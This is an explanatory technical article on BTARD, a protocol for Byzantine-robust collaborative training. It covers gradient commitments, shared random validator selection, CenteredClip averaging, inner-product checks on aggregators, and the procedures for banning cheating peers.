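# Catching dishonest workers in collaborative training by re-checking their gradients

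## Collaborative training and the workers who can corrupt it

In collaborative training, many separate owners use their computers to train a single machine-learning model. They usually connect over the internet and often do not know one another. Volunteer science projects such as Folding@home work the same way, with people lending idle machines to a computation too large for one laboratory. Small research groups and individuals can together train a neural network that none of them could afford to train alone. But they have to trust one another, because every machine's work goes into the same model. One machine that returns wrong numbers, either because its graphics card is faulty or because its owner intends it to, can spoil the result for everybody.

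Researchers have tried to limit the damage by combining the machines' contributions in ways that reduce the influence of outliers. They have also tried having some machines repeat the work of others and expelling any that cheated. Gorbunov, Borzunov and colleagues (2022) thought the first approach was insufficient, so in *Secure Distributed Training at Scale* they combined it with the second in a protocol called BTARD (Byzantine-Tolerant All-Reduce).

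### How peers share the work

A neural network has a large number d of adjustable values called weights. At each of many training steps, the computer runs a small random sample of examples (a batch) through the network, measures the error, and computes the gradient, a list of d numbers giving the direction in which the error rises fastest. It then moves the weights slightly in the opposite direction. Because a batch is only a sample, its gradient is a noisy estimate of the gradient over the whole dataset. This noise is harmless in ordinary training, but attackers can pass off corrupted gradients as noisy ones.

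In data-parallel training each participating machine, or peer, holds a full copy of the model. At step t, peer i draws its own batch and computes its own gradient gᵢ. The n peers average their gradients, and everyone applies the same update with step size γ:

$$x^{t+1} = x^t - \gamma \cdot \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} g_i$$

The copies therefore stay identical. If sixteen peers each process eight examples, they obtain the gradient of a batch of 128 in roughly the time one peer needs for eight, plus the time to exchange the results.

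That exchange uses the most resources. The simplest arrangement is a parameter server, a central machine that collects all the gradients and sends back the updated model. With 16 million weights and 16 peers, the server must receive 256 million numbers at every step and send out as many again, and doubling the peers doubles the load.

Butterfly All-Reduce works without the server. Each of the 16 peers cuts its gradient vector into 16 slices of a million numbers. Peer 1 receives everyone's first slice, averages them, and sends the result to the other peers. Peer 2 does the same with the second slice, and so on. Each peer sends about 15 million numbers in the first exchange and 15 million in the second, and the total would hardly change with 32 peers. A peer can now cheat either when computing its gradient or when averaging its slice. But the slices do not overlap, so a wrong average can be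 traced to the one peer responsible for it. Gorbunov and colleagues chose the Butterfly variant partly for this reason.

### What one false vector can do

Suppose five peers train a model with a single parameter. Four are honest and send 0.9, 1.1, 1.0 and 1.0. The fifth can make the average −10 by sending −54, because (4 − 54)/5 = −10. *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017) proved that if the update is a weighted sum of the peers' vectors with non-zero weights, a single attacker who knows the other vectors can make it equal any vector. Changing the weights does not help unless someone knows which peer is the attacker and sets its weight to zero.

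Picking the one vector that lies closest to all the others withstands a single attacker but not two. One attacker can pull the mean away from the honest values while the other sends a value at the new mean. If a sixth peer joins the example and sends −10, the mean of all six values is exactly −10. The value nearest the mean always has the smallest sum of squared distances to the rest, so the rule selects the sixth peer's value. Blanchard and colleagues proposed Krum to address this. It scores each vector only by its distance to its nearest neighbours and keeps the best-scoring one.

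### The threat model

In computer science, a Byzantine participant is one that may deviate from the protocol in any way, whether from malice or a fault. BTARD is designed for n peers, of whom b are Byzantine, with the share δ = b/n below one half. The design assumes that the attackers collude and know the model, the data, the defence, and the honest peers' gradients. The only information they lack is the honest peers' private keys, which they would need to forge signed messages, and the outcome of the shared random draw that decides whose work gets checked, which they cannot foresee.

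The setup also assumes that all peers can read the whole training set, so one peer can repeat another's calculation. It further assumes that the set of attackers is fixed from the start. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*, pointed out that if different peers could turn Byzantine in each round, no algorithm would converge to the right answer.

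A rule that judges vectors only by comparing them with each other can guarantee a bounded error only if fewer than half the peers are attackers. *Byzantine Machine Learning* (Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues, 2026) measures a rule by its worst-case squared error relative to the spread of the honest vectors, and shows that with b attackers among n peers, this error is at least b/(n − 2b). With 16 peers, the minimum is 0.3 for 3 attackers and 3.5 for 7, and with 8 attackers the error has no finite bound.

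### Six ways to attack

BTARD's evaluation used six attacks, in the forms given here.

| Attack | What each attacker sends |
|---|---|
| Sign flipping | The opposite of its true gradient, multiplied by 1,000 |
| Random direction | A vector, also enlarged 1,000 times, in a random direction that all attackers share |
| Label flipping | A gradient computed on wrong labels; with ten classes numbered 0 to 9, label l becomes 9 − l |
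| Delayed gradient | Its true gradient from 1,000 steps earlier |
| Inner product manipulation (IPM) | The honest peers' average gradient times −ε, with ε = 0.1 or 0.6 |
| "A little is enough" (ALIE) | A vector shifted away from the honest average but still inside the normal spread of gradients |

The first two attacks are crude. Their vectors are so long that a length check would catch them in practice, but Gorbunov and colleagues deliberately left out that check to stress-test their averaging rule. IPM and ALIE are subtler, and both were first presented to show that respected defences fail.

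Xie, Koyejo and Gupta (2019), in *Fall of Empires*, observed that the defences of the time guaranteed only that the aggregate would lie within some distance of the true gradient. Training instead requires an aggregate that points roughly the right way, meaning that its inner product with the true gradient is non-negative. In their toy example, three honest workers send −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, with mean 0.1, and two attackers send −4 and −2. The median of the five values is −0.1, which is close to the honest mean but has the wrong sign, so the model takes a step in the wrong direction. The danger grows late in training, when the true gradient shrinks towards zero but the noise does not.

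The small-ε form of the attack does limited harm to plain averaging. If 7 of 16 peers send −0.6 times the honest average, the mean still points in the right direction, but at 30% of its proper length. The attack does more harm to Krum, because the attackers' identical vectors are close together and therefore score well. If Krum selects one of them, the whole update points in the reverse direction.

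*A Little Is Enough* (Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg, 2019) introduced the ALIE attack. The attackers can estimate the mean μ and standard deviation σ of each coordinate from honest gradients computed on their own machines. They all send μ + zσ, choosing the largest z at which they still expect a few honest peers to lie further out. With 24 attackers among 50 peers, two honest values beyond theirs are enough to make theirs the median, and the normal distribution then gives z = 1.75. With 7 attackers among 16, z is about 1.15. No single value looks odd, yet in the second case the median moves by about 1.15 standard deviations, while a plain average would move by only half of one. A training run with no defence may therefore suffer less from ALIE than one that uses the median as its defence.

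*Cross-Attack Robust Aggregation for Federated Learning* (2026) supports this with measurements on a 100-class image task in which 30% of participants ran ALIE. Undefended averaging reached an accuracy of 0.355, compared with 0.234 for the coordinate-wise median and 0.202 for Multi-Krum, which averages several of Krum's best-scoring vectors. The honest participants held differing data, which is harder for robust rules to handle than BTARD's shared dataset.

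### CenteredClip and its radius

The averaging rule inside BTARD is CenteredClip, which Karimireddy and colleagues introduced. It starts from a guess v, by default the previous round's result, and lets every peer's vector pull on that guess. The average pull gives a better guess v′, and the rule can then repeat the step from there:

$$v' = v + \frac{p_1 + p_2 + \dots + p_n}{n}, \qquad p_i = \begin{cases} g_i - v & \text{if } \lVert g_i - v\rVert \le \tau \\ \tau\,\dfrac{g_i - v}{\lVert g_i - v\rVert} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

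Here gᵢ is the vector from peer i, pᵢ is its pull, and τ is the clipping radius. A vector within distance τ of the current guess has its full pull. If a vector is further away, its pull keeps the same direction but is only as strong as it would be at distance τ.

With a first guess of v = 1 and τ = 0.5, the four honest values among the five peers above pull by −0.1, 0.1, 0 and 0. The false value of −54 is 55 units away but pulls by only −0.5, so the first pass gives 1 − 0.5/5 = 0.9. Further passes settle at 0.875, whereas plain averaging gave −10. Gorbunov and colleagues give τ·b/n as the most that b attackers can shift the output, which is 0.1 here. That limit applies to a single pass, and repeated passes can evidently shift the output slightly further.

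The radius τ determines whether the rule behaves more like the mean or the geometric median, which is the point with the smallest total distance to all the vectors. If τ is very large, nothing is clipped and the result is the mean. As τ approaches zero, every vector has the same small influence regardless of its distance, and the result approaches the geometric median. A small τ therefore limits the damage from very large false vectors, but it also brings the result closer to the median that ALIE exploits. In their image-classification tests, Gorbunov and colleagues tried τ = 10, which clipped almost no honest vectors, and τ = 1, which clipped almost half.

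The proof by Karimireddy and colleagues covers attacker shares only up to 10%, which is less than the threat model allows, and its constant of 4,000 is far too loose to predict what happens in practice.

### Why a better average is not enough

Even a good rule leaves some error in each round, and attackers can make the errors add up. Karimireddy and colleagues proved this for every method whose output would stay the same if someone reshuffled the peers' vectors in each round. The median, the trimmed mean and Krum all belong to this class, and so does CenteredClip when peers send it raw gradients. For any such method there are problems, even well-behaved convex ones, on which the final error stays at or above the order of

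$$\frac{\delta\sigma^2}{\mu}$$

however long training runs. In this formula σ² is the variance of the gradient noise, and μ now stands for the curvature of the problem.

A rule that ignores history can't reliably tell attackers from honest peers, because two different runs could look the same to it. In one run, a fifth of the peers are attackers who always shift their gradients slightly in one direction. In the other, every peer is honest, and the data happen to produce gradients with the same shift one time in five. Once the vectors are shuffled, the runs look alike, so the rule must give the same answer in both. But the correct answers differ, because the shifted gradients are real information in the second run and false in the first. Telling the runs apart requires a record of which peer sent which gradient in each round, since the shifted gradients always come from the same peers only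 in the first run.

One way to use that record is worker momentum, in which each peer sends a running average of its own gradients. Averaging cancels most of the honest peers' noise over time but not a steady false bias, so the bias begins to stand out. Karimireddy and colleagues proved that momentum converges when combined with a suitable robust aggregation rule, and later work has supported the method. In *Byzantine-Robust Distributed SGD*, Ruan, Wang and Liu (2026) used matching upper and lower bounds to show that momentum removes the lasting error from gradient noise but not the error from differences between the honest peers' data. With a shared public dataset, that second error disappears too.

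Work on aggregation continues, and some of the obstacles are practical. According to Huang, Shao and Baluta (2026), in *Watermarking for Byzantine Robust LLM Training*, most of the rules with the best theoretical guarantees require too much computation for large language models, but they name one recent method, RandEigen, as attaining its guarantee at that scale. The method in *Bant* (Molodtsov, Medyakov and colleagues, 2026) requires only one reliably honest worker rather than an honest majority, but its central server must hold trusted data and score every gradient against it. A group of strangers without a server has no trusted party to do this scoring.

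Momentum does not remove the attackers, who stay in the run and keep slowing it. In the bound that Karimireddy and colleagues obtained, the number of steps that attackers add grows as 1/ε⁴, where ε is the size of gradient at which training may stop. The corresponding term for BTARD grows as 1/ε², so halving ε multiplies the first term by 16 and the second by 4. The two settings differ somewhat, because BTARD may ban peers. BTARD's term also includes a large factor that depends on the number of peers and validators, so it is smaller only when ε is small enough.

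Blanchard and colleagues noted in 2017 that a server could cancel an attacker's influence by giving it zero weight, if the server knew which worker was the attacker. They also considered having every machine repeat the same computation, but rejected this because the extra computation would defeat the purpose of sharing the work. In BTARD, a few peers at each step recompute only a small random sample of what others sent, and peers proven to have cheated are banned. CenteredClip limits the harm an attacker can do before it is banned, and an attacker who keeps cheating can expect to send only a finite number of false vectors before an honest validator is randomly assigned to check it.

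## One training step, from commitment to check

A validator is a peer that spends a training step rechecking the work of another peer, the target. To expose a false gradient, the validator must be able to repeat the target's calculation exactly, and the target must have committed to its answer before learning that it would be checked. Most details of a BTARD step, especially the order of events, follow from these two requirements.

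### Committing to a gradient

A step starts from a seed, a public number that determines which training examples a peer must use. Peer i computes its seed for step t + 1 by hashing its own number, i, together with rᵗ, a random number that all the peers produced jointly during step t. A hash function turns any data into a short string, and in practice nobody can find different data that give the same string. Anyone who knows the seed and the current weights can compute the same gradient as peer i.

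If peers could pick their own examples, an attacker could search thousands of batches for the one whose true gradient did the most harm. A validator who repeated the calculation would find nothing wrong.

Peer i computes its gradient, cuts it into n slices, and commits to them by broadcasting a hash of each one. Peers sign everything they broadcast and ban any peer that signs two different hashes for the same slice. Each slice needs its own hash because it goes to a different peer, which must be able to check it without seeing the rest of the gradient.

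Peers send their slices only after all the hashes have arrived. Otherwise, an attacker could wait for a slice from every honest peer and use them to design its own vector. Committing first doesn't rule out such attacks, because the seeds are public and colluders with enough computing power can calculate the honest gradients themselves, but doing so takes time. Gorbunov and colleagues left ALIE and inner product manipulation out of their language-model tests because the attackers would have needed an extra All-Reduce at every step, which is hard to do efficiently on separate machines.

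Each recipient, called an aggregator, compares the slices it receives with the published hashes. If one doesn't match, the aggregator can have the sender removed from the run, but it is then removed too. If they all match, it applies CenteredClip to the slices, broadcasts a hash of the result, and sends the result to every peer. Without this second hash, an aggregator could send different averages to different peers, and their copies of the model would diverge.

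The peers wait until this point to make the shared random draw that produces the next random number. The draw selects m validators and m targets, all different peers, and assigns one target to each validator. If it came before the gradient hashes, attackers who were selected could behave well for that step while the others cheated without risk. Drawing after peers exchange slices but before they publish the slices' hashes would also be too early. An attacker could send false slices to colluding aggregators, wait to see whether it was a target, and publish the hashes of its true gradient if it was.

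Every peer then updates its weights without waiting for the checks, so a false gradient does enter the model. During the next step, the validators recompute their targets' gradients instead of computing their own, and compare the results with the published hashes. A mismatch leads to an accusation. Gorbunov and colleagues run the draw and the checks in the background while peers work on the next gradients, so peers must wait for one another only twice per step.

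### The shared random draw

No single peer can be trusted to pick the validators, so all the peers have to pick them together. BTARD does this by extending a method Manuel Blum published in 1983 for two people to toss a coin over the telephone.

Each peer chooses a random string of bits, xᵢ, and a second, long random string as padding. It broadcasts a hash of its own number, xᵢ and the padding. When all the hashes are in, everyone reveals both strings, and everyone checks them against the hashes. The peers then combine the strings with the XOR operation, which sets each bit of the result to 1 if an odd number of peers have a 1 in that position:

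$$r = x_1 \oplus x_2 \oplus \dots \oplus x_n$$

If three peers reveal 1010, 0110 and 0011, the result is 1111. When one peer chooses its string at random and keeps it secret until the others have committed, every result is equally likely, however the others chose theirs.

Without the hashes, the last peer to send its string could choose the outcome. After seeing 1010 and 0110, whose XOR is 1100, it could send 1100 to make the result 0000. Without the padding, an attacker could hash all sixteen four-bit strings and see which one matched an honest peer's commitment. Gradient hashes need no padding because anyone can compute an honest gradient from its seed, so it isn't secret.

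Each peer includes its number in the hash to prevent copying. Otherwise an attacker could broadcast an honest peer's commitment as its own, wait for the honest peer to reveal its strings, and then reveal the same ones. Two identical strings cancel under XOR, so the honest peer's contribution would be lost.

### Leaving before the result is public

A commitment stops a peer from changing its string but cannot force the peer to reveal it. The last peer to reveal can compute the result before anyone else, a weakness that *RANDGENER* (2023) calls the last-revealer attack. *Cryptocurrency Smart Contracts for Distributed Consensus of Public Randomness* (2019) describes a two-person version in which Alice waits until Bob has revealed his number, then quits if she doesn't like the outcome.

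In BTARD, an attacker that had just sent a false gradient would abort any draw that assigned an honest validator to check it. Suppose one draw in ten does this. If the attacker can force one repeat without penalty, it is caught only when both draws assign it an honest validator, so its risk falls to one in a hundred. With unlimited repeats and no penalty, it would never be caught.

The problem also affects the Ethereum blockchain, which chooses who may add blocks using a running random value that block proposers update in turn. If a proposer withholds its block, the value stays the same and the chain moves on. *Optimal RANDAO Manipulation in Ethereum* (2024) explains that whoever controls the last k proposers of a period can therefore choose among 2ᵏ results, so controlling the last two gives four choices. *RANDAO Manipulation in the Presence of MEV* (2026) still treats the value as open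 to manipulation, with roughly $80 billion staked on the network.

BTARD peers ban everyone who aborts the draw, then restart it without them. Gorbunov and colleagues conclude that this eliminates the bias. An attacker that aborts to save a colluding peer from a check loses the peer that aborted. It also can't see the new result in advance, because the remaining peers choose new strings, whereas the Ethereum attacker can compare the possible results before choosing one.

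The attackers can at best exchange one banned peer for another when each step has one validator. With several validators, one abort might save two or three attackers who had all drawn honest validators, so some bias seems to remain. But the attackers lose a peer with each repeat, and they have only b peers.

The ban can also remove honest peers, because the others cannot tell an internet connection that fails halfway through the draw from a deliberate abort. Volunteers' machines often come and go. In *Agora*, Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026) trained an 8.6-billion-parameter language model on 330 contributors' machines and counted 607 departures in 40 days. They did not use BTARD's draw, and a machine that leaves between steps need not disrupt one, so the figure is only a rough guide to how often a strict rule might ban an honest peer.

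Other protocols handle missing strings more gently. *Cryptocurrency Smart Contracts for Distributed Consensus of Public Randomness* describes a time lock, a puzzle that anyone can solve, but only after a minimum time. If Alice locks her string for an hour and everybody has to reveal within five minutes, she cannot learn the result in time to influence it, and the others can eventually recover her string if she disappears. Lee and Gee (2025), in *Commit-Reveal²*, instead randomize the order in which participants reveal, so that an attacker cannot arrange to be last.

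Other methods keep the bias negligible as long as more than half the participants are honest. Gorbunov and colleagues cite a 1986 proof by Cleve that no method can do this against a dishonest majority. An attacker might obtain such a majority by posing as many peers.

### Testing an average without seeing its inputs

The draw decides whose gradient a validator recomputes, but attackers also average slices of the update. If 7 of the 16 peers are attackers, they average 7 of the 16 slices in every update. A false average affects only the slices that attackers average, but it can do more harm than a false gradient because nothing clips it afterwards.

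If every peer checked the averaging by repeating all of it, each would need all the others' gradients and would take on the load of a parameter server.

BTARD peers instead test a property that only the correct average has. CenteredClip keeps adjusting its guess until the pulls on it cancel. In the earlier example, with one false value of −54 and τ = 0.5, the rule settled at 0.875. There the four honest values pull by 0.025, 0.225, 0.125 and 0.125, which makes 0.5, and the false one pulls by −0.5. In general, if pᵢ is the pull of peer i's slice on the published average ĝ, then ĝ is correct when

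$$p_1 + p_2 + \dots + p_n = 0$$

Each peer knows its own slice and has received ĝ, so it can compute its own pull, but the pull is as long as the slice itself. To avoid sending it, the peers use the shared random number to generate a random direction z, the same one for everybody. Each peer then broadcasts only the inner product of z with its pull, which is a single number. Because inner products add up,

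$$\langle z, p_1\rangle + \langle z, p_2\rangle + \dots + \langle z, p_n\rangle = \langle z,\; p_1 + p_2 + \dots + p_n\rangle$$

and the right-hand side is zero if the pulls cancel. If they don't, they add up to some other vector R, and the sum is zero only when z happens to be perpendicular to R. In two dimensions this is true of just two directions on the whole circle. In any higher dimension the perpendicular directions also make up a vanishingly thin part of the sphere, so a random z has zero probability of being one of them. For all 16 slices together, the peers broadcast 256 inner products.

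In this example, three peers have gradients (1, 0), (0, 1) and (2, 2), and τ is so large that nothing is clipped. The correct average is therefore the mean, (1, 1), and each peer's pull is its gradient minus the average. The draw gives z = (0.6, 0.8), and we compare the true mean with a false one, (1.5, 1).

| Gradient | Pull on (1, 1) | Inner product with z | Pull on (1.5, 1) | Inner product with z |
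|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (0, −1) | −0.8 | (−0.5, −1) | −1.1 |
| (0, 1) | (−1, 0) | −0.6 | (−1.5, 0) | −0.9 |
| (2, 2) | (1, 1) | 1.4 | (0.5, 1) | 1.1 |
| Sum | (0, 0) | 0 | (−1.5, 0) | −0.9 |

The false mean gives −0.9, so every peer can see that something is wrong with this slice, even though only the aggregator has seen the other peers' gradients.

The order matters here too. Aggregators must publish the hashes of their averages before anyone knows z. An aggregator that knew z = (0.6, 0.8) in advance could move the mean at right angles to it, for example from (1, 1) to (1.8, 0.4). The pulls would then add up to (−2.4, 1.8), whose inner product with z is −1.44 + 1.44 = 0, so the false mean would pass the check.

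The test also constrains honest aggregators. Karimireddy and colleagues found that a single pass of CenteredClip is often enough in practice. But in the example with the false value of −54, one pass gives 0.9, where the pulls add up to −0.1, so an honest aggregator that stopped there would fail the test. BTARD aggregators therefore have to repeat the passes until the result hardly changes.

The proof assumes that peers reach the exact solution. In practice, they stop slightly short of it and their computers round numbers (Gorbunov and colleagues stopped at a tolerance of 10⁻⁶), so peers have to accept sums that are only close to zero. This lets some small errors through, including errors larger than the tolerance. In a slice of a million numbers, the inner product of an error with a random direction of length 1 is typically only about a thousandth of the error's length.

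### When colluders misreport

The peers must trust the reported inner products, at least at first. Suppose the aggregator in the example is an attacker that has published (1.5, 1), and the peer with the gradient (2, 2) is its accomplice. The two honest peers report −1.1 and −0.9. The accomplice should report 1.1 but reports 2.0. This makes the sum zero, so the public test does not detect the attack.

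The aggregator received all the slices, so it can calculate every peer's inner product and contradict the accomplice. An honest aggregator does this, so lying to it achieves nothing, but a dishonest one doesn't report the lie. A dishonest aggregator doesn't even need an accomplice, because it also contributes a gradient and can misreport the inner product for that gradient.

The false report of 2.0 is what an honest calculation would give if the accomplice had computed the gradient (3.5, 2). The mean of (1, 0), (0, 1) and (3.5, 2) is (1.5, 1). So the accomplice may have published the hash of its true gradient, (2, 2), while sending (3.5, 2) to an aggregator willing to overlook the mismatch.

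A validator assigned to the accomplice can detect this without the aggregator's help. It recomputes (2, 2) from the seed and finds the hash correct. It also has the published average and z, so it can calculate that the inner product should have been 1.1. If the accomplice had instead published the hash of (3.5, 2), its report would have been consistent but the hash would have been wrong.

Gorbunov and colleagues prove the general version of this argument. To be safe from every possible validator, each attacker must report the inner product computed from its true gradient. But if all the reports are true, they add up to zero only when the average is correct. Attackers who publish a false average must therefore either fail the public test or include at least one peer whose lie a validator could find. An honest validator who finds the lie can also accuse the aggregator of failing to object to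 it.

This works only if the attackers don't know who will be checked when they decide which of them will lie. Peers can report inner products only after the draw that fixes z. If the same draw also names the validators and targets, the colluders can assign the whole discrepancy to an attacker whom no honest validator will check. With several attackers and only one validator, there would almost always be such an attacker. A second draw for the validators and targets, after all the reports are in, would close this gap but add another round of messages.

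Gorbunov and colleagues' formal algorithm selects the validators after the aggregation and its reports. Their shorter outline selects z and the validators in a single draw, which they recommend to save waiting time. A single draw does not weaken the check on false gradients, because the attackers have already published the hashes by then. For false averages, the separate draw seems safer.

### Distances and the majority vote

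The inner-product test is the second of three checks that BTARD peers apply to every average. In the first, called Verification 1, each peer also publishes the distance between its own slice and the published average. The distance determines how strongly CenteredClip should have clipped that slice. With τ = 0.5, a slice at distance 2 has its difference from the average scaled to a quarter. The aggregator compares each distance with the slice it received and objects if they disagree.

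BTARD also needs Verification 2 because distances alone would not expose a colluder who sent its aggregator a different slice from the one it had committed to. Slices on opposite sides of the average can be equally far from it, so the colluder could send a mirror image of its true slice and report the correct distance. The inner product with a random direction distinguishes the two slices.

The distances serve a further purpose. Until a validator catches them, colluders can make the inner products add up to zero for any false average, even one that would wreck the model in a single step. Verification 3 limits how far they can go. Each peer reports whether its slice is further than a threshold Δ_max from the published average. If more than half of the peers say that it is, everyone repeats the aggregation of that slice, a procedure called CheckAveraging. The analysis sets the threshold at

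$$\Delta_{\max} = \frac{(1+\sqrt{3})\sqrt{2}\,\sigma}{\sqrt{n-m}}$$

where σ² is the variance of the noise in a whole gradient and n − m is the number of peers that computed one. If the noise is spread evenly, a single slice has a variance of about σ²/(n − m), so the threshold is roughly 3.9 times the typical noise in a slice. As long as the vote does not trigger a re-check, the expected squared error of a falsified slice is at most about 42σ²/(n − m). Attackers can still push the average well outside the normal noise, but they cannot push it arbitrarily far.

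Repeating an aggregation takes a lot of extra work, so the vote shouldn't trigger it often by accident. If everybody is honest and the number of peers computing gradients, n − m, is at least 170, the probability of a false alarm is at most about 3/(n − m) per step. With 200 such peers, the bound is 1.5%, or one false alarm in about 66 steps. Attackers can provoke extra re-checks by cheating, but only until random validation removes them.

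These figures assume that attackers make up no more than about a tenth of the peers and that very large deviations in the gradients are rare. Many runs would not meet these assumptions. Gorbunov and colleagues note that the second is unrealistic for some language tasks, such as training the text model BERT, and they analyse a variant with additional clipping for these tasks.

The first assumption matters because attackers can refuse to vote against a false average. If 7 of 16 peers are attackers and none of them votes, all nine honest peers must vote to reach a majority. A false average close enough to just one honest peer's slice would then escape the re-check.

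CenteredClip needs a radius τ suited to the number of active attackers, which the peers don't normally know. For this realistic case, the proof sets τ to infinity, which turns the clipping off, so the majority vote has to limit the damage done in each step. The experiments kept a finite τ, so the tested protocol differs from the proved one.

### Other ways to protect the average

Later systems have protected the averaging step more simply, but they give up some of what BTARD offers. *Incentivised Orchestrated Training Architecture (IOTA)* (Quinque, Aboudib and colleagues, 2025) describes a network that pays its participants, called miners, for training work. The network also uses a form of Butterfly All-Reduce, but two miners average each slice independently, so a disagreement shows that at least one result is wrong. Each pair of miners has its own slice, so 50 miners need 1,225 slices. A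 miner that falsifies all its averages therefore disagrees with nearly every other miner and is easy to identify. In an illustration with 50 miners, the 10 dishonest ones stood out clearly.

Comparing two results is easier than testing inner products and works for any averaging rule whose results both miners can reproduce, but miners must do all the averaging twice. Colluding miners can also evade the check by agreeing on a false average for a slice they share. Ten colluders would share 45 of the 1,225 slices, or 3.7%. Quinque and colleagues argue that collusion is impossible because a central coordinator hands out the assignments and each miner knows only its own, but two colluders could presumably compare their lists and find the slice they share. In BTARD, a third peer may still expose colluders who agree on a false average, provided the attackers learn the validators' names too late to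 plan around them.

Avraham and colleagues avoided the problem in their run by having contributors send their slices to machines belonging to the operator, Pluralis Research, which did all the averaging. They did this for reliability, because if an aggregator drops out, every peer has to fall back on its own local values for that slice. This also prevents contributors from falsifying an average, but everyone has to trust the operator's machines.

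## How an accusation is settled and who is banned

A validator's accusation is not enough to ban a target, because the validator may be an attacker lying about an honest peer. The other peers have no basis for a vote either, because they have not recomputed the target's gradient. Gorbunov and colleagues therefore have every peer repeat the disputed calculation, in a procedure called ACCUSE that bans either the target or the accuser. For offences that leave no calculation to repeat, BTARD has another procedure, ELIMINATE, in which a peer can remove another without proof but must also leave the run.

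### Repeating the disputed calculation

Suppose peer 3 checks peer 8 in a run with 16 peers and finds that one of peer 8's hashes is wrong. Peer 3 broadcasts a signed accusation. Every other peer then takes the model weights from that step, derives peer 8's training examples from peer 8's seed, and computes the gradient. It cuts the gradient into 16 slices, hashes each one, and compares the results with the hashes peer 8 published. If any hash differs, it bans peer 8.

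If all the hashes match, the peers check the numbers that peer 8 reported about the averaging. They recompute its distances and inner products, and check that the inner products for the slice it averaged add up to zero. Any error here also leads to a ban. If the peers find no error, they ban peer 3. Gorbunov and colleagues cite as a precedent the Code of Hammurabi, whose first law prescribed death for anyone who accused another person of murder and could not prove it.

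Each honest peer bans another peer on its own by adding it to a local blocklist, ignoring its messages, and training on without it. Honest peers all repeat the same calculation on the same broadcast messages, so they reach the same verdict without discussing it. Because the verdict doesn't depend on a vote, attackers could not clear a colluder or convict an honest peer even if they outnumbered the honest peers.

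The procedure requires honest machines to compute exactly the same gradient from the same inputs. If one graphics card rounded a number differently from the others, the peers might ban an honest validator. A ban does not undo the update that included the false gradient.

One accusation can remove several attackers. If a validator accuses the accomplice from the earlier example, which reported an inner product of 2.0 instead of 1.1, the peers ban both the accomplice and the aggregator that approved the false number. If the accomplice had misreported three slices to three colluding aggregators, they would ban all four attackers.

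This additional penalty makes sense only for fraud in the averaging. An attacker that computes a false gradient can publish hashes, send slices and report inner products that all match it. An honest aggregator would find everything consistent and approve it. The aggregator could discover the fraud only by recomputing the gradient, which is the validator's job, so the peers should not ban the aggregator for covering up.

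An aggregator can also accuse a peer that reports a false distance or inner product for a slice the aggregator averaged. If the inner products for a slice don't add up to zero and its aggregator has accused nobody, the aggregator must be at fault, and any peer can accuse it.

### Why attackers run out of accusations

An honest peer accuses another only after finding a real error, so its accusation gets an attacker banned. A false accusation can come only from an attacker, who is then banned for making it. Every accusation therefore removes at least one attacker, so b attackers can cause at most b accusations. In the image-classification tests, which lasted 25,000 steps, 7 attackers could have forced the group to recompute a disputed gradient at most 7 times.

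A false accusation is therefore a poor use of an attacker. If all seven attackers made one, the run would continue with nine honest peers and no attackers, and each peer would only have to compute a few extra gradients. Attackers also can't freely choose when to accuse, because peers immediately ban anyone who validates a peer that the draw did not assign to it. A dishonest validator does better by approving a colluder's work without checking it, since peers cannot use ACCUSE to punish that.

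### Offences that only one peer can see

ACCUSE works when other peers can verify the offence from public information. If peer 8 never sends peer 5 its slice, peer 5 can complain, but peer 8 can reply that it did, and nobody else took part in the exchange. Recomputing peer 8's gradient wouldn't settle the dispute, because the gradient and its hashes may be correct.

| Offence | Who can detect it | Response |
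|---|---|---|
| Publishing no gradient hash, or two conflicting ones | Every peer | Immediate ban |
| Computing a false gradient and publishing its hashes | A validator | ACCUSE |
| Reporting a false distance or inner product | The slice's aggregator or a validator | ACCUSE |
| Withholding a slice, or sending one that does not match its hash | The recipient | ELIMINATE |

In their overview of attacks, Gorbunov and colleagues use ELIMINATE to handle false distances and inner products, but their detailed algorithm uses ACCUSE. ACCUSE seems the better choice because any peer can prove these errors by recomputing the values, so no honest peer needs to leave.

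To use ELIMINATE, peer 5 broadcasts a signed request to remove both itself and peer 8, and the other peers carry it out without investigating. If the request didn't also remove its sender, an attacker could use it to remove every honest peer in turn. The signature prevents attackers from sending a request in an honest peer's name.

If b of the n peers are attackers, removing one attacker and one honest peer leaves b − 1 attackers among n − 2 peers. Their share falls whenever they were in the minority:

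$$\frac{b-1}{n-2} < \frac{b}{n} \quad\text{exactly when}\quad b < \frac{n}{2}$$

With 7 attackers among 16 peers, removing one attacker and one honest peer leaves 6 attackers among 14, and the attackers' share falls from 43.8% to 42.9%. After four such removals there are 3 attackers among 8 peers, or 37.5%. After seven there are no attackers, but only two honest peers are left. Attackers who use ELIMINATE this way cannot take over the run, but they can deprive it of most of its computing power.

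An attacking majority would gain from the same exchange. If 9 of 16 peers are attackers, one exchange leaves 8 of 14, which raises their share to 57.1%, and after seven exchanges only attackers remain. Unlike ACCUSE, ELIMINATE therefore depends on an honest majority.

Clulow and Moore had proposed the same exchange for wireless networks with no central authority in *Suicide for the Common Good* (2006), comparing it to a bee that dies after stinging an intruder. They considered it suitable only where no conclusive proof exists, because an accuser with proof has no reason to sacrifice itself. BTARD likewise has one procedure for accusations that can be proved and uses this exchange for those that can't.

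Another condition is that two honest nodes are unlikely to accuse each other. Volunteers training over the internet could have serious trouble meeting it. If peer 5's connection fails while an honest peer is sending it a slice, peer 5 sees a missed deadline and may ask for both peers to be removed. A single failed transfer would then end the honest majority, leaving 7 honest peers and 7 attackers. The claim that every removal eliminates at least one attacker therefore assumes that data sent between honest peers always arrive in time.

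Clulow and Moore also require honest nodes to value the network above their own place in it. They consider this reasonable if one owner deploys all the nodes, as with sensors on a battlefield, but less so if each node has its own owner, as in file sharing. Collaborative training resembles file sharing in this respect. A volunteer who joined to get the finished model may rather tolerate one missing slice than lose their own place.

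Moore, Clulow and colleagues (2007) added in *New Strategies for Revocation in Ad-Hoc Networks* that the exchange lets an attacker choose its victim, so a low-value node can remove the most valuable one. BTARD's arithmetic is also based on the number of peers, not on what each contributes, so an attacker could sacrifice its slowest machine to remove the volunteer with the fastest machine.

### The order in which peers process requests

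Broadcast messages can reach different peers in different orders. Suppose an attacker broadcasts three requests, each to remove itself and a different honest peer. If the peers carried out all three, three honest peers would be removed along with the attacker. If each peer carried out only the first request it received, they could disagree about who was still in the run.

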